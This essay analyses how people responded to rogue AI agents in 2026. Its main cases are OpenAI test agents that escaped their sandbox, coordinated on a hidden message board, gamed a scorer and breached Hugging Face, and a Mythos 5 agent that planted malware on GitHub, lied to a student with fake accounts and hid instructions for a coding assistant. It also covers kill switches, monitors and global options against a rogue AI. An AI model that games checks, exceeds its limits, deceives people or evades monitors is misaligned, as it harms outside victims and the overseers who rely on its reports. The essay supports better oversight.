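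But much of the activity they found was not part of the exercise. Each agent was supposed to break into one program, which did not require searching OpenAI's network. Agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another should not have been exchanging messages. The responders correctly identified where the alarm came from, but that did not make the activity harmless, because the agents had already gone rogue.

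The on-call staff also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. Agents had created their administrator accounts the day before the June alert, but OpenAI reports that its responders found an unauthorized account on 5 July. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff knew that the other team had seen agents use this store to reach the internet in May. If they did, they should have been much more worried to see agents using it to move around the network.

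OpenAI does not estimate how much stopping the test would have set back its work. A stop would have lost the agents' unfinished work, perhaps several days of computing for those with the largest budgets, and delayed researchers' results. But OpenAI could have run the test again, and no customer depended on it. When the company did pause some of its tests in early July, it restarted them about two days later. A pause of that length inconveniences researchers but does not disrupt daily life for the public.

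The staff may have had a harder choice than this suggests. If hacking tests set off a port-sweep alarm every few days, a responder who stopped the test each time would make testing almost impossible, and colleagues would soon ask him to be more selective. OpenAI does not report how often staff received such alerts, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual this one looked. The message board should still have stood out. Staff could have reported it to someone senior in a few minutes and let the test run while that person read the report.

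### Repair and restart

The agents used the package store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found the unauthorized account and programs that let agents run commands on the store. They took the store offline that day, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt store running by early on 6 July. They removed the shared login from new test and training runs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

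This response was far more thorough than the one in June, but it had a serious gap. OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time," although the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had noticed it in May.

The report does not show where the information got lost. The responders may never have passed it on, they may have written it in a ticket that nobody senior read, or someone may have told a leader who did not see why it mattered. Blaming the on-call staff alone for the silence would therefore be unfair.

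A leader who did not know about the board may have seen the incident as a faulty product that engineers had now repaired. The repair also removed the most visible sign of the larger problem. Moving to a new copy of the store erased all the messages on the old board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it did not stop agents from starting another.

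OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and its researchers launched several large experiments with tens of thousands of agents. The earliest ones METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC. A few minutes after midnight, agents reached a public website. By the afternoon of 8 July, they had a new message board.

### The break-in and how OpenAI found out

Agents with impossible tasks began working together to cheat. They soon discovered how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check their methods. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

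On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins left exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. On 11 July agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal credentials and then to run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

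Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the package store. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their sandbox and created another administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

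Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes this week of ignorance as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the days of the attack, but the monitoring worked in June. A tool raised an alert within a day of the agents becoming administrators, and people read it and traced it to the right test.

### Would a stop on 27 June have prevented the attack?

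The Next Web reported in its headline that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI made a weaker claim, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did respond before the attack, on 5 July, and the attack still happened.

If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and done nothing more, the agents' administrator accounts and all their notes would have stayed in the package store, where agents in the next run could have found them. The store's failure on 4 July, which led responders to the accounts, might also not have happened. OpenAI could therefore have known less in early July than it did.

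If the on-call staff had stopped the run and investigated it as thoroughly as responders did on 5 July, they could have found the unauthorized accounts, repaired the flaw and restarted the tests on about 29 June. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the restart, so on the same timetable they would have broken in on about 3 July. The timing might have been different, because the agents escaped in July through a separate flaw that nobody knew about. But repairing the first flaw a week earlier would not have closed that one.

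The outcome would probably have changed only if someone had also told the leaders about the message board and they had treated it as a reason not to restart. METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI could have kept agents from writing to the package store, or done without the store. After 20 July it removed the store from that part of its research systems and initially blocked all outgoing network access. If it had taken those steps before 7 July, the agents could not have used the same route to Hugging Face.

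It is uncertain whether the leaders would have done so. They could already have known on 5 July that AI agents had taken over an internal system. That should have been alarming enough, but the tests restarted two days later, so one more troubling fact might not have made a difference.

Other people at OpenAI had also contributed, by giving many runs the same login and by keeping tasks in the test that its creators had warned might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A researcher who removed them might have done more to prevent the attack than any responder could, though this could have weakened the test, because no one can be sure that an unsolved task is impossible.

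The on-call staff's advice was probably a mistake, given what they had already seen and how little would have been lost by pausing. But it was one of several missed chances to prevent the attack, and the people who later approved the restart had more time and better evidence.

### What the independent review could check

METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out its review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI limited the review to agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, so it did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or what the company planned to change.

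METR therefore offers no judgement on the advice of 27 June, even though the date falls within the period it could examine. All but one of its records come from 7 July or later. The exception comes from an agent that gained administrator rights on 26 June and shows that agent finding a message board, which confirms that the board existed the day before the alert. OpenAI's own report is the only evidence of what the responders saw and what their leaders knew, and OpenAI has an interest in how people read it.

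METR also ran an automated search for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six had considered it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that there was "No user" to notify. Another treated reporting some exposed credentials as somebody else's job. A third called for urgent containment after finding a private key, but addressed its appeal to the other agents on the message board. METR warns that the AI tools it used for the search were often unreliable, so it may have missed a few cases.

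Companies should not count on one agent to report another, at least not without giving it a way to do so. Some of the agents' reasons are familiar from human organizations. At Abu Ghraib, for example, Sergeant Davis also left it to others to object. One agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but carried on, partly because its "peers" were doing it.

### What followed

OpenAI had to rebuild much of the infrastructure the agents had compromised. By 23 July it had shut down the runs that used the model behind most of the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

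On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research systems. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold at the time of the announcement.

The pause had other causes besides the advice in June. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models became more capable. OpenAI was also concerned that a model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It might have paused some training in August even without the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack made a pause much easier to justify.

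The legal consequences were still developing in late August. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but only once the model is on the market. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the hacking, so the duty may not have applied.

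### A quiet mistake

The officers who turned "strategic corporal" into a warning were thinking of soldiers who acted rashly. On 27 June the on-call staff held back. They believed they understood the alarm and did not interrupt their colleagues' work, which probably seemed the calm, sensible choice at the time. If they had stopped the test and found nothing serious, they might have had to explain the lost days to annoyed researchers, whereas they were unlikely to be asked why they had let it continue as planned.

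Failing to act can do more harm than acting rashly when stopping would cause little disruption and the danger grows while people wait. Stopping the run needlessly on 27 June would have delayed some test results, while letting it continue gave the agents another week in control of the package store. Both conditions matter. The soldier at an Afghan checkpoint also faced a danger that grew by the second, but for him acting needlessly meant killing a family. The OpenAI case is also only one example, remembered because it ended badly, and nobody has published a list of the alerts that the company's staff rightly ignored.

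The failure to report upward is harder to excuse, because reporting does not require the same judgement. A responder who is unsure whether agents' messages to one another are dangerous can ask someone who knows more. Corporal Hernandez knew whom to call, but OpenAI's responders may not have had an obvious person to ask, since communication between agents fell somewhere between computer security and AI safety.

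### OpenAI's changes to its incident response

OpenAI more or less concedes this, writing that agents may behave in new ways that do not fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing them can require several kinds of specialist. It is therefore adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. Each of the procedure's four parts corresponds to a weakness that appeared between May and July.

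| Planned change | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity | Responders saw unauthorized communication between agents on 27 June, and the test continued |
| A set route for reports from monitoring tools and employees | A team noticed the message board in May, but its existence was not apparent to response leaders in early July |
| Named teams that must take part in the response | Leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communication |
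| Clear rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | On-call staff "advised" on 27 June, and OpenAI has not said who decided |

The list of behaviours is to include unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries, both of which occurred on 27 June. With such a list, the staff would not have had to decide for themselves whether a message board was important enough to mention.

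OpenAI has also delegated authority to the people who answer the most serious alerts by giving them the option to end an experiment themselves. It expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and it is working on a system to end a test if nobody responds. When responders are in doubt, the default has apparently changed from continuing a test to pausing it. If this rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

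Whether staff following the rule would have paused the test on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alert. The port sweep was real, so on a strict reading they would have. But they might have reasoned that hacking is normal in a hacking test and called the alert false. The rule will also be hard to follow if alerts are frequent. OpenAI wants to monitor the reasoning of every model with access to tools, and it has found that cheating is common in training. Staff who have to pause work several times a day will be under pressure to call alerts false within the half hour.

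OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, although it is easier to design a monitor for an attack one has already studied. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted, and in June they already had two weeks' warning.

The rule about who may approve a restart could be the most useful of these changes. In July OpenAI's engineers repaired the flaw they had found and the tests resumed within about two days, before the leaders of incident response understood how the agents had been working together. Whoever approves the next restart will need to ask what the agents were doing as well as whether the software is fixed, and to hear from the people who answered the first alert. OpenAI was still writing the procedure when it published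 its report and had not yet said who that person would be.

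## Other front-line responses to rogue agents in 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed that one of its machines running a hacking test was sending data out through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended its tests within an hour. A month earlier, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced a similar alarm to a similar test and advised that the test could continue.

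### AISI stops its tests

The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in all. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The agents could therefore reach the outside world without having to escape from anything.

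In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert and soon found that one agent had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. AISI then declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that AISI also suspended access to four models across the organization, including two that had done nothing wrong in these tests.

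AISI writes only that "we" took these decisions. The security team raised the alarm and the evaluation team investigated it, so someone on either team may have ordered the stop. A manager may also have ordered it, since an hour was long enough to ask one.

Whoever decided to stop the tests had clearer evidence than OpenAI's staff did in June, because an attack on a stranger's software, unlike a port sweep, could not plausibly be part of a hacking test. News of the Hugging Face intrusion was also less than two weeks old. Stopping did little harm, since AISI could repeat the tests and no member of the public was relying on them.

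Stopping every run was wiser than stopping only the one that had caused concern, because agents in other runs could have carried on with what that run had left behind. One agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages.

The hour started at the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI found it through general monitoring of its network because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI might have taken much longer to notice if one agent had not used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Until the alert, the people the agent had targeted had to deal with it themselves.

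### A student and a maintainer refuse

The agent's main target was a developer who maintained myNetwork, a free program for scanning computer networks. The developer's email address used a domain that the agent had come across in its test network, and the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would help it complete its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but the maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent used the name miraholt31 to propose a change that looked like a fix for a crash but contained hidden code for installing malware.

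Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, spotted it. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, he had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his CV. He had no role in myNetwork, but he posted a public warning that the change contained malware.

The agent denied it and altered the code to look harmless. It also created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to claim that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would not look coordinated. It then used the miraholt31 account to thank Brandt for her "independent verification".

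During Hawaii's false alarm, residents could have mistaken a phone alert and a radio warning for two separate sources. On GitHub, the agent deliberately created the same false impression of separate sources. Requiring two people to approve each change would not have protected myNetwork if the maintainer had counted each stranger's account as a person, because the agent could have made as many accounts as it needed.

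Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, so he looked for evidence that did not come from either account. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess it. The isolation was a sensible precaution, because the agent briefly had access to the environment in which a suspicious outsider, probably Demir, was testing the code. Demir concluded that he had been right, and the maintainer confirmed that the change contained malware and rejected it "for security reasons".

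The maintainer did not need anyone's permission to refuse the proposal. If miraholt31 had been an honest programmer, the maintainer could have reopened it the next day, and users would have waited a little longer for a repair. If the maintainer had accepted it, the malware might have run on other people's computers before anyone could withdraw it. Refusing was therefore the right choice even if the code was probably safe. Demir had less authority than the maintainer and could only warn. Like Corporal Hernandez's call to the neighbouring unit, his warning gave a missing fact to the person who could act.

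Security experts told Reuters that attacks of this type, which reach victims through software they already trust, can have very wide effects. The NotPetya attack of 2017 paralysed institutions across Ukraine. The reports do not include the number of myNetwork users, however, and the agent was apparently seeking access to the developer's systems, not the users', so it would be speculation to claim that Demir and the maintainer prevented a strategic effect. But the maintainer of a program that thousands of companies depend on would face the same decision, possibly with no more help.

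The refusal also might not have been enough. The agent emailed malicious files to the maintainer and another developer to try to steal a GitHub login and accept the change itself. It also hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a message about another of the maintainer's projects. A maintainer who lets such an assistant accept changes delegates the decision to software that an attacker may be able to instruct. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

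GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, and the agent appealed. Appeals make it safer to suspend accounts quickly because they make wrongful suspensions easy to undo. But whoever hears the appeal has to recognize a plausible lie, just as the maintainer did.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI models at work in its research. OpenAI's main promise in *Control Room* is that a model's output will stop within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

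*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job, such as a training run or a test. Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. The job includes this number in every request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring program sends its number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engine then refuses the job's requests.

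OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers keep changing the code of their own jobs, so a safeguard in that code could easily break. Putting it there also means that the stop does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the myNetwork attack in a simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary of its earlier work and made 16 other changes indicating that the target was a real person. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

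The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. The engine handles too many requests to run a new check for each one, so it may rely on an answer it received before the job was terminated. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, someone or something must first notice a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set targets for these steps in August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alert.

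If both steps take the full time, the agent can work for an hour before Control Room's 35-second delay begins. That delay would be about 1% of the total, so eliminating it would make little difference. OpenAI would save far more time by letting a monitoring program order the stop itself, which would remove most of the second half-hour.

Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done. CIOL notes that the rest of a research job may keep running without the model's output. Programs that an agent has installed on someone else's computer may keep running too. In July, Control Room could have stopped OpenAI's agents from sending new commands to Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove whatever the agents had left there.

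### Software with authority to stop a job

Both researchers and an automatic monitor, an AI model that watches other models during training, can order a stop through Control Room. OpenAI has therefore given a program a power that its on-call staff apparently lacked, or did not think they had, in June. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor detected an incident in September in which a model in training managed to contact an outside chatbot.

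That result is encouraging, but it is only one case. CIOL reports that OpenAI has given no figures for how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Monitors may also be especially likely to miss agents like the one that attacked myNetwork. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating its target as simulated, and they warn that a monitor may accept such reasons and raise no alert. A person can make the same mistake, as OpenAI's responders perhaps did in June.

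False alerts do limited harm when each stop affects only one research job. Suppose OpenAI runs 5,000 jobs a day and the monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand. Five groups of researchers would then lose some time each day and have to ask for a restart. OpenAI could tolerate this if the monitor also caught an occasional real attack.

Model output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down, because the engines refuse every request until it is working again. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. An attacker who disabled Control Room would then stop OpenAI's research instead of freeing the agents.

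### The American guide

In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test very capable AI, which the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI). The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards; the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence; and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes the practices.

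The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and, in doing so, compromises the limits its operator has set. They define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, what OpenAI's staff found on 27 June was at least a near-miss, even if they thought no harm would follow.

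National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions an attacker causes by feeding an agent hidden instructions. This distinction helps in working out afterwards what went wrong, but it is much less useful to a person on night duty, who usually cannot tell why an agent is sending files to a stranger and should stop it either way.

The agencies recommend that operators have shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, a safeguard fails, or a monitor stops working or shows signs of tampering. The policy for monitors is especially sensible, because an agent that nobody can observe may be doing anything. Operators should also preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators, so a responder should not delete everything.

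These arrangements differ in how clearly they assign the power to stop and restart work.

| Arrangement | Who may order a stop | Practice drills | Who may approve a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's response in July | Not named; AISI writes "we" | None mentioned | Not named |
| OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, August | The safety, security and research teams that receive the alert | None mentioned | Not named; staff cleared paused jobs one by one |
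| NIST, NSA and CISA guide, October | Apparently left to each operator's shutdown policy | Recommended | Senior leadership |
| OpenAI's Control Room, November | A researcher or an automatic monitor | None mentioned in Raj's account | Not named |

None of them clearly gives a minimum rank for ordering a stop. This may be deliberate for a research job, because a junior researcher who stops a harmless run does little damage. But a new employee who reads that "teams" should pause an activity may assume this means someone more senior. The employer could avoid this by telling each person on the rota, by name, that they may order the stop alone.

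### Who may restart

The agencies give their clearest guidance on restarts. They say operators should confirm that the monitors, activity logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before agents run again. They also say senior leaders should allow training or testing to resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

It makes sense to require more seniority for a restart than for a stop. The person who orders a stop often has only minutes to decide and poor information. By the time anyone proposes a restart, there should be records to read and people to question, and in research, waiting another day seldom does much harm. Colonial Pipeline worked roughly this way. Any employee could stop the fuel, but the company had to check the whole system before starting it again.

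Senior approval gives little protection if the person approving knows too little. OpenAI's leaders could have run checks like these before the 7 July restart and still not have known about the agents' message board.

Control Room may leave a smaller gap. It terminates a job by its number, and a new job gets a new number. A researcher could presumably start the same work again unless someone also withdrew its safety case, the approved argument that the work is safe. OpenAI requires a safety case for every research job that uses agents, so whoever approves safety cases may in practice decide whether terminated work can restart.

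OpenAI has also restarted work more cautiously since July. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of job separately. Some resumed under new controls, while others stayed paused for weeks. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models again. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

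### Practising a stop

National Law Review lists drills among the preparations that the agencies recommend. A stand-down drill rehearses stopping work and, ideally, restarting it. In a simple version, the organizer can trigger an alert about a dummy job at two in the morning. The on-call responder has to find the job's number, decide what to do, order the stop and check that the model has stopped. The responder then writes a short report for the person who would approve a restart. The organizer times each step to see whether noticing, deciding or stopping causes most of the delay.

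Hawaii's drill went wrong because an officer who mistook it for a real attack could alarm the whole state. A responder who mistakes a stand-down drill for a real emergency only stops a dummy job, as the organizer intends. The drill can therefore be a surprise and use the real controls, as long as the responder cannot easily stop a colleague's job by typing the wrong number.

Practising on a dummy job with an obvious fault would teach staff to work the controls, but not to judge an alarm that seems to have an innocent explanation, as the one on 27 June did. It would be better to use records of real alerts, some harmless and some not, and have the responder decide within the time limit. The group could then discuss the decision, as Marines do after a tactical decision game. Staff also need to practise restarts, as Amazon's engineers discovered.

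### People outside the laboratories

The American guide mainly addresses a group that did not include Demir or the maintainer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this focus. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. He has an interest in selling protection to such people, but the delays he lists are serious. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days.

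A police officer who receives such a tip cannot stop the model and probably does not know that a model sent it. The agencies recommend that companies set up channels for outside reports, which would help someone who knows whose agent it is. But Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. People in his position have to protect themselves with ordinary checks, such as testing unfamiliar code in isolation or confirming a tip with a second source. These checks work whether the liar is a person or a machine, and they do little harm if the stranger is honest.

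### Services that the public uses

Control Room does not cover the services that OpenAI sells to the public. The company has separate tools for taking those down, according to Raj. Unlike a research job, a public AI service cannot stop for a day without people outside the company noticing.

The rules that suit research could do a lot of harm in a widely used service. If a monitor could shut down a service with ten million users, a single false alert would interrupt all of them. If the service also stopped whenever the safety system failed, a software fault could have the same effect. Some users would only be inconvenienced for an afternoon, but others might rely on the service for a hospital's paperwork or a company's payments and might need days to recover, as some of Colonial's customers did after the fuel came back.

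The danger has to be correspondingly greater or more certain to justify the stop. A responder who sees one customer's agent attacking a stranger can cut off that agent and leave everyone else connected. Shutting down the whole service makes sense only if the fault is in the model itself, or if nobody can tell which agents are affected while the harm is spreading. The person who judges this has to do so quickly, and needs to know beforehand which customers cannot manage without the service.

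Lawmakers have also considered a compulsory off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act has been proposed, and the UK government has rejected a kill-switch amendment. A legal power to order a shutdown would be most useful against a company that refused to act. It would be less useful in the first hour of an incident, because officials would depend on the company's staff to tell them what the model was doing and which systems to turn off.

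## Which actions a junior analyst can safely take alone

A junior analyst on night duty who sees an AI agent misbehaving might pause the agent or disconnect the whole company from the internet. An employer can safely let the analyst pause the agent without approval. Whether the analyst should also be allowed to disconnect the company alone depends on how many people it would affect, how easily staff could undo it, and how much damage the agent would do while the analyst waited for approval.

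### Ranking actions by reach and reversibility

The table starts with the actions that do least harm if the alarm is false.

| Action | Whom it reaches | What undoing it involves | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent and keep its files | One job or one customer | Restarting it, usually within minutes | The junior analyst |
| Suspend a group of credentials (logins and keys) | The people and programs that use them | Switching them back on and repairing jobs that failed | The junior, for groups on a list agreed beforehand |
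| Disconnect a company or a cloud region (a cluster of data centres) | Everybody who depends on it | Reconnecting, possibly over days, while lost business stays lost | A senior on duty, though a junior might order a short hold |
| Halt a payment network | Shops, employers and households across a country | Clearing a backlog and convincing people that their money is safe | The network's executives, with the central bank |
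| Accuse a foreign government, or enter a computer abroad | Relations between states | An apology, which may not be enough | National leaders or people they have authorized |
| Shut down the internet or take another global measure | Nearly everyone | Unknown | Heads of government |

The order is only approximate. Suspending the one login that a hospital's laboratory uses could do more harm than disconnecting a small company for an hour. An analyst can't work out at three in the morning which login belongs to the laboratory, so employers need to mark their essential systems in advance.

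How an analyst carries out an action also matters. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an automatic defence system that may cut off a user's session by itself but needs human authorization to destroy a credential. The system must also prepare a script for reversing each action before proposing it. Both rules would suit a junior analyst. Suspending 300 logins is much easier to undo than deleting them, and it keeps an intruder out equally well.

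An action can quickly move up the ranking. Suppose a payment network handles three million payments an hour. Halting it for ten minutes interrupts half a million of them, and most customers try again. If the halt lasts four hours on payday, people may start withdrawing cash, and cash machines may run out even after the network returns. A junior analyst could still safely block one compromised account, which might be enough.

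Some engineers have tried to combine reach and reversibility in a single score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for repairing faults in online services, which uses this formula:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the reach of the proposed action, *B*max is the largest reach of any action considered in that incident, and *r* is how easily staff can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. The engineers compared 30 past recoveries and set *r* at 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a human.

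With these settings, GuardedAct can restart something on its own only if the restart's reach is less than about 44% of the largest option's. But restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.90, even if it affects every customer. Because the formula measures reach against the other options, a drastic action can also pass when the alternatives are worse. An employer who borrowed the formula would need to add a fixed limit on reach. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for repairing computer networks that blocks any action over such a limit and refers it to a human operator.

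### Accusations and global measures

Accusing a foreign government ranks higher than halting payments, although it breaks no machines, because a mistaken accusation can set off a response that nobody can undo. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. The participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyber attack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else.

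A junior analyst should pass on the addresses, files and times that might identify the attacker, and leave publicly naming a culprit to others. Entering a foreign computer to look for better evidence is also unsafe to do alone, for the same reasons that military units need senior approval to do it.

Global measures would be even harder to reverse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It considers only an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe.

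The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so their electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong enough field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Walls weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better protected buildings. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, and people would need it to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

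Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do completely. The government could try to take control of the companies that route most of the world's traffic, but many of the largest are outside the United States. It could also attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

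The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the alternatives but calls them highly speculative. Their owners might also lose control of them.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis. If governments know which machines the AI is using, cutting power to a data centre would do far less damage. His analysis is also a good argument for letting junior analysts pause single agents freely, because an AI is easiest to stop while it is still running in one place.

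### Weighing a false action against a delay

Whether a junior analyst can safely act alone depends on how much harm the action might do and on what the attacker does while the junior waits for a senior to answer. A simple model can weigh these factors by comparing two ways of handling the same alert. Either the junior decides at once, or the junior passes the alert to a senior, who decides *T* minutes later.

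Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real. The junior fails to act on a real alert with probability *mj*, and the senior with probability *ms*. The junior acts on a false alert with probability *aj*, and the senior with probability *as*. Missing an attack causes damage *D*, acting on a false alert causes damage *C*, and an attack causes damage *d* for each minute the senior takes to answer.

If the alert is real, asking the senior delays the response by *T* minutes, which adds *d* × *T* in damage. This counts only if the senior then stops the attack, with probability 1 − *ms*, because *D* already includes all the damage from an attack that nobody stops. But the senior misses fewer attacks than the junior would, which reduces the expected damage by (*mj* − *ms*) × *D*. The advantage of letting the junior decide is therefore the expected damage from the delay minus the expected damage from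 the extra missed attacks.

If the alert is false, delay does no harm, and the junior's only effect is to cause more false actions, at an extra cost of (*aj* − *as*) × *C*. Real alerts make up a share *p* of the total and false ones make up the rest. Weighting each result by its share shows that the junior should decide when

*p*[(1 − *ms*)*dT* − (*mj* − *ms*)*D*] > (1 − *p*)(*aj* − *as*)*C*

Suppose one alert in ten is real. The junior misses 10% of real attacks and acts on 20% of false alerts, while the senior makes each mistake 5% of the time. A missed attack costs $100 million, each minute of delay costs $1 million, and the senior takes 30 minutes to answer. If acting on a false alert costs $10 million, the average costs per alert are as follows.

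| Source of cost | Junior decides at once | Senior decides after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
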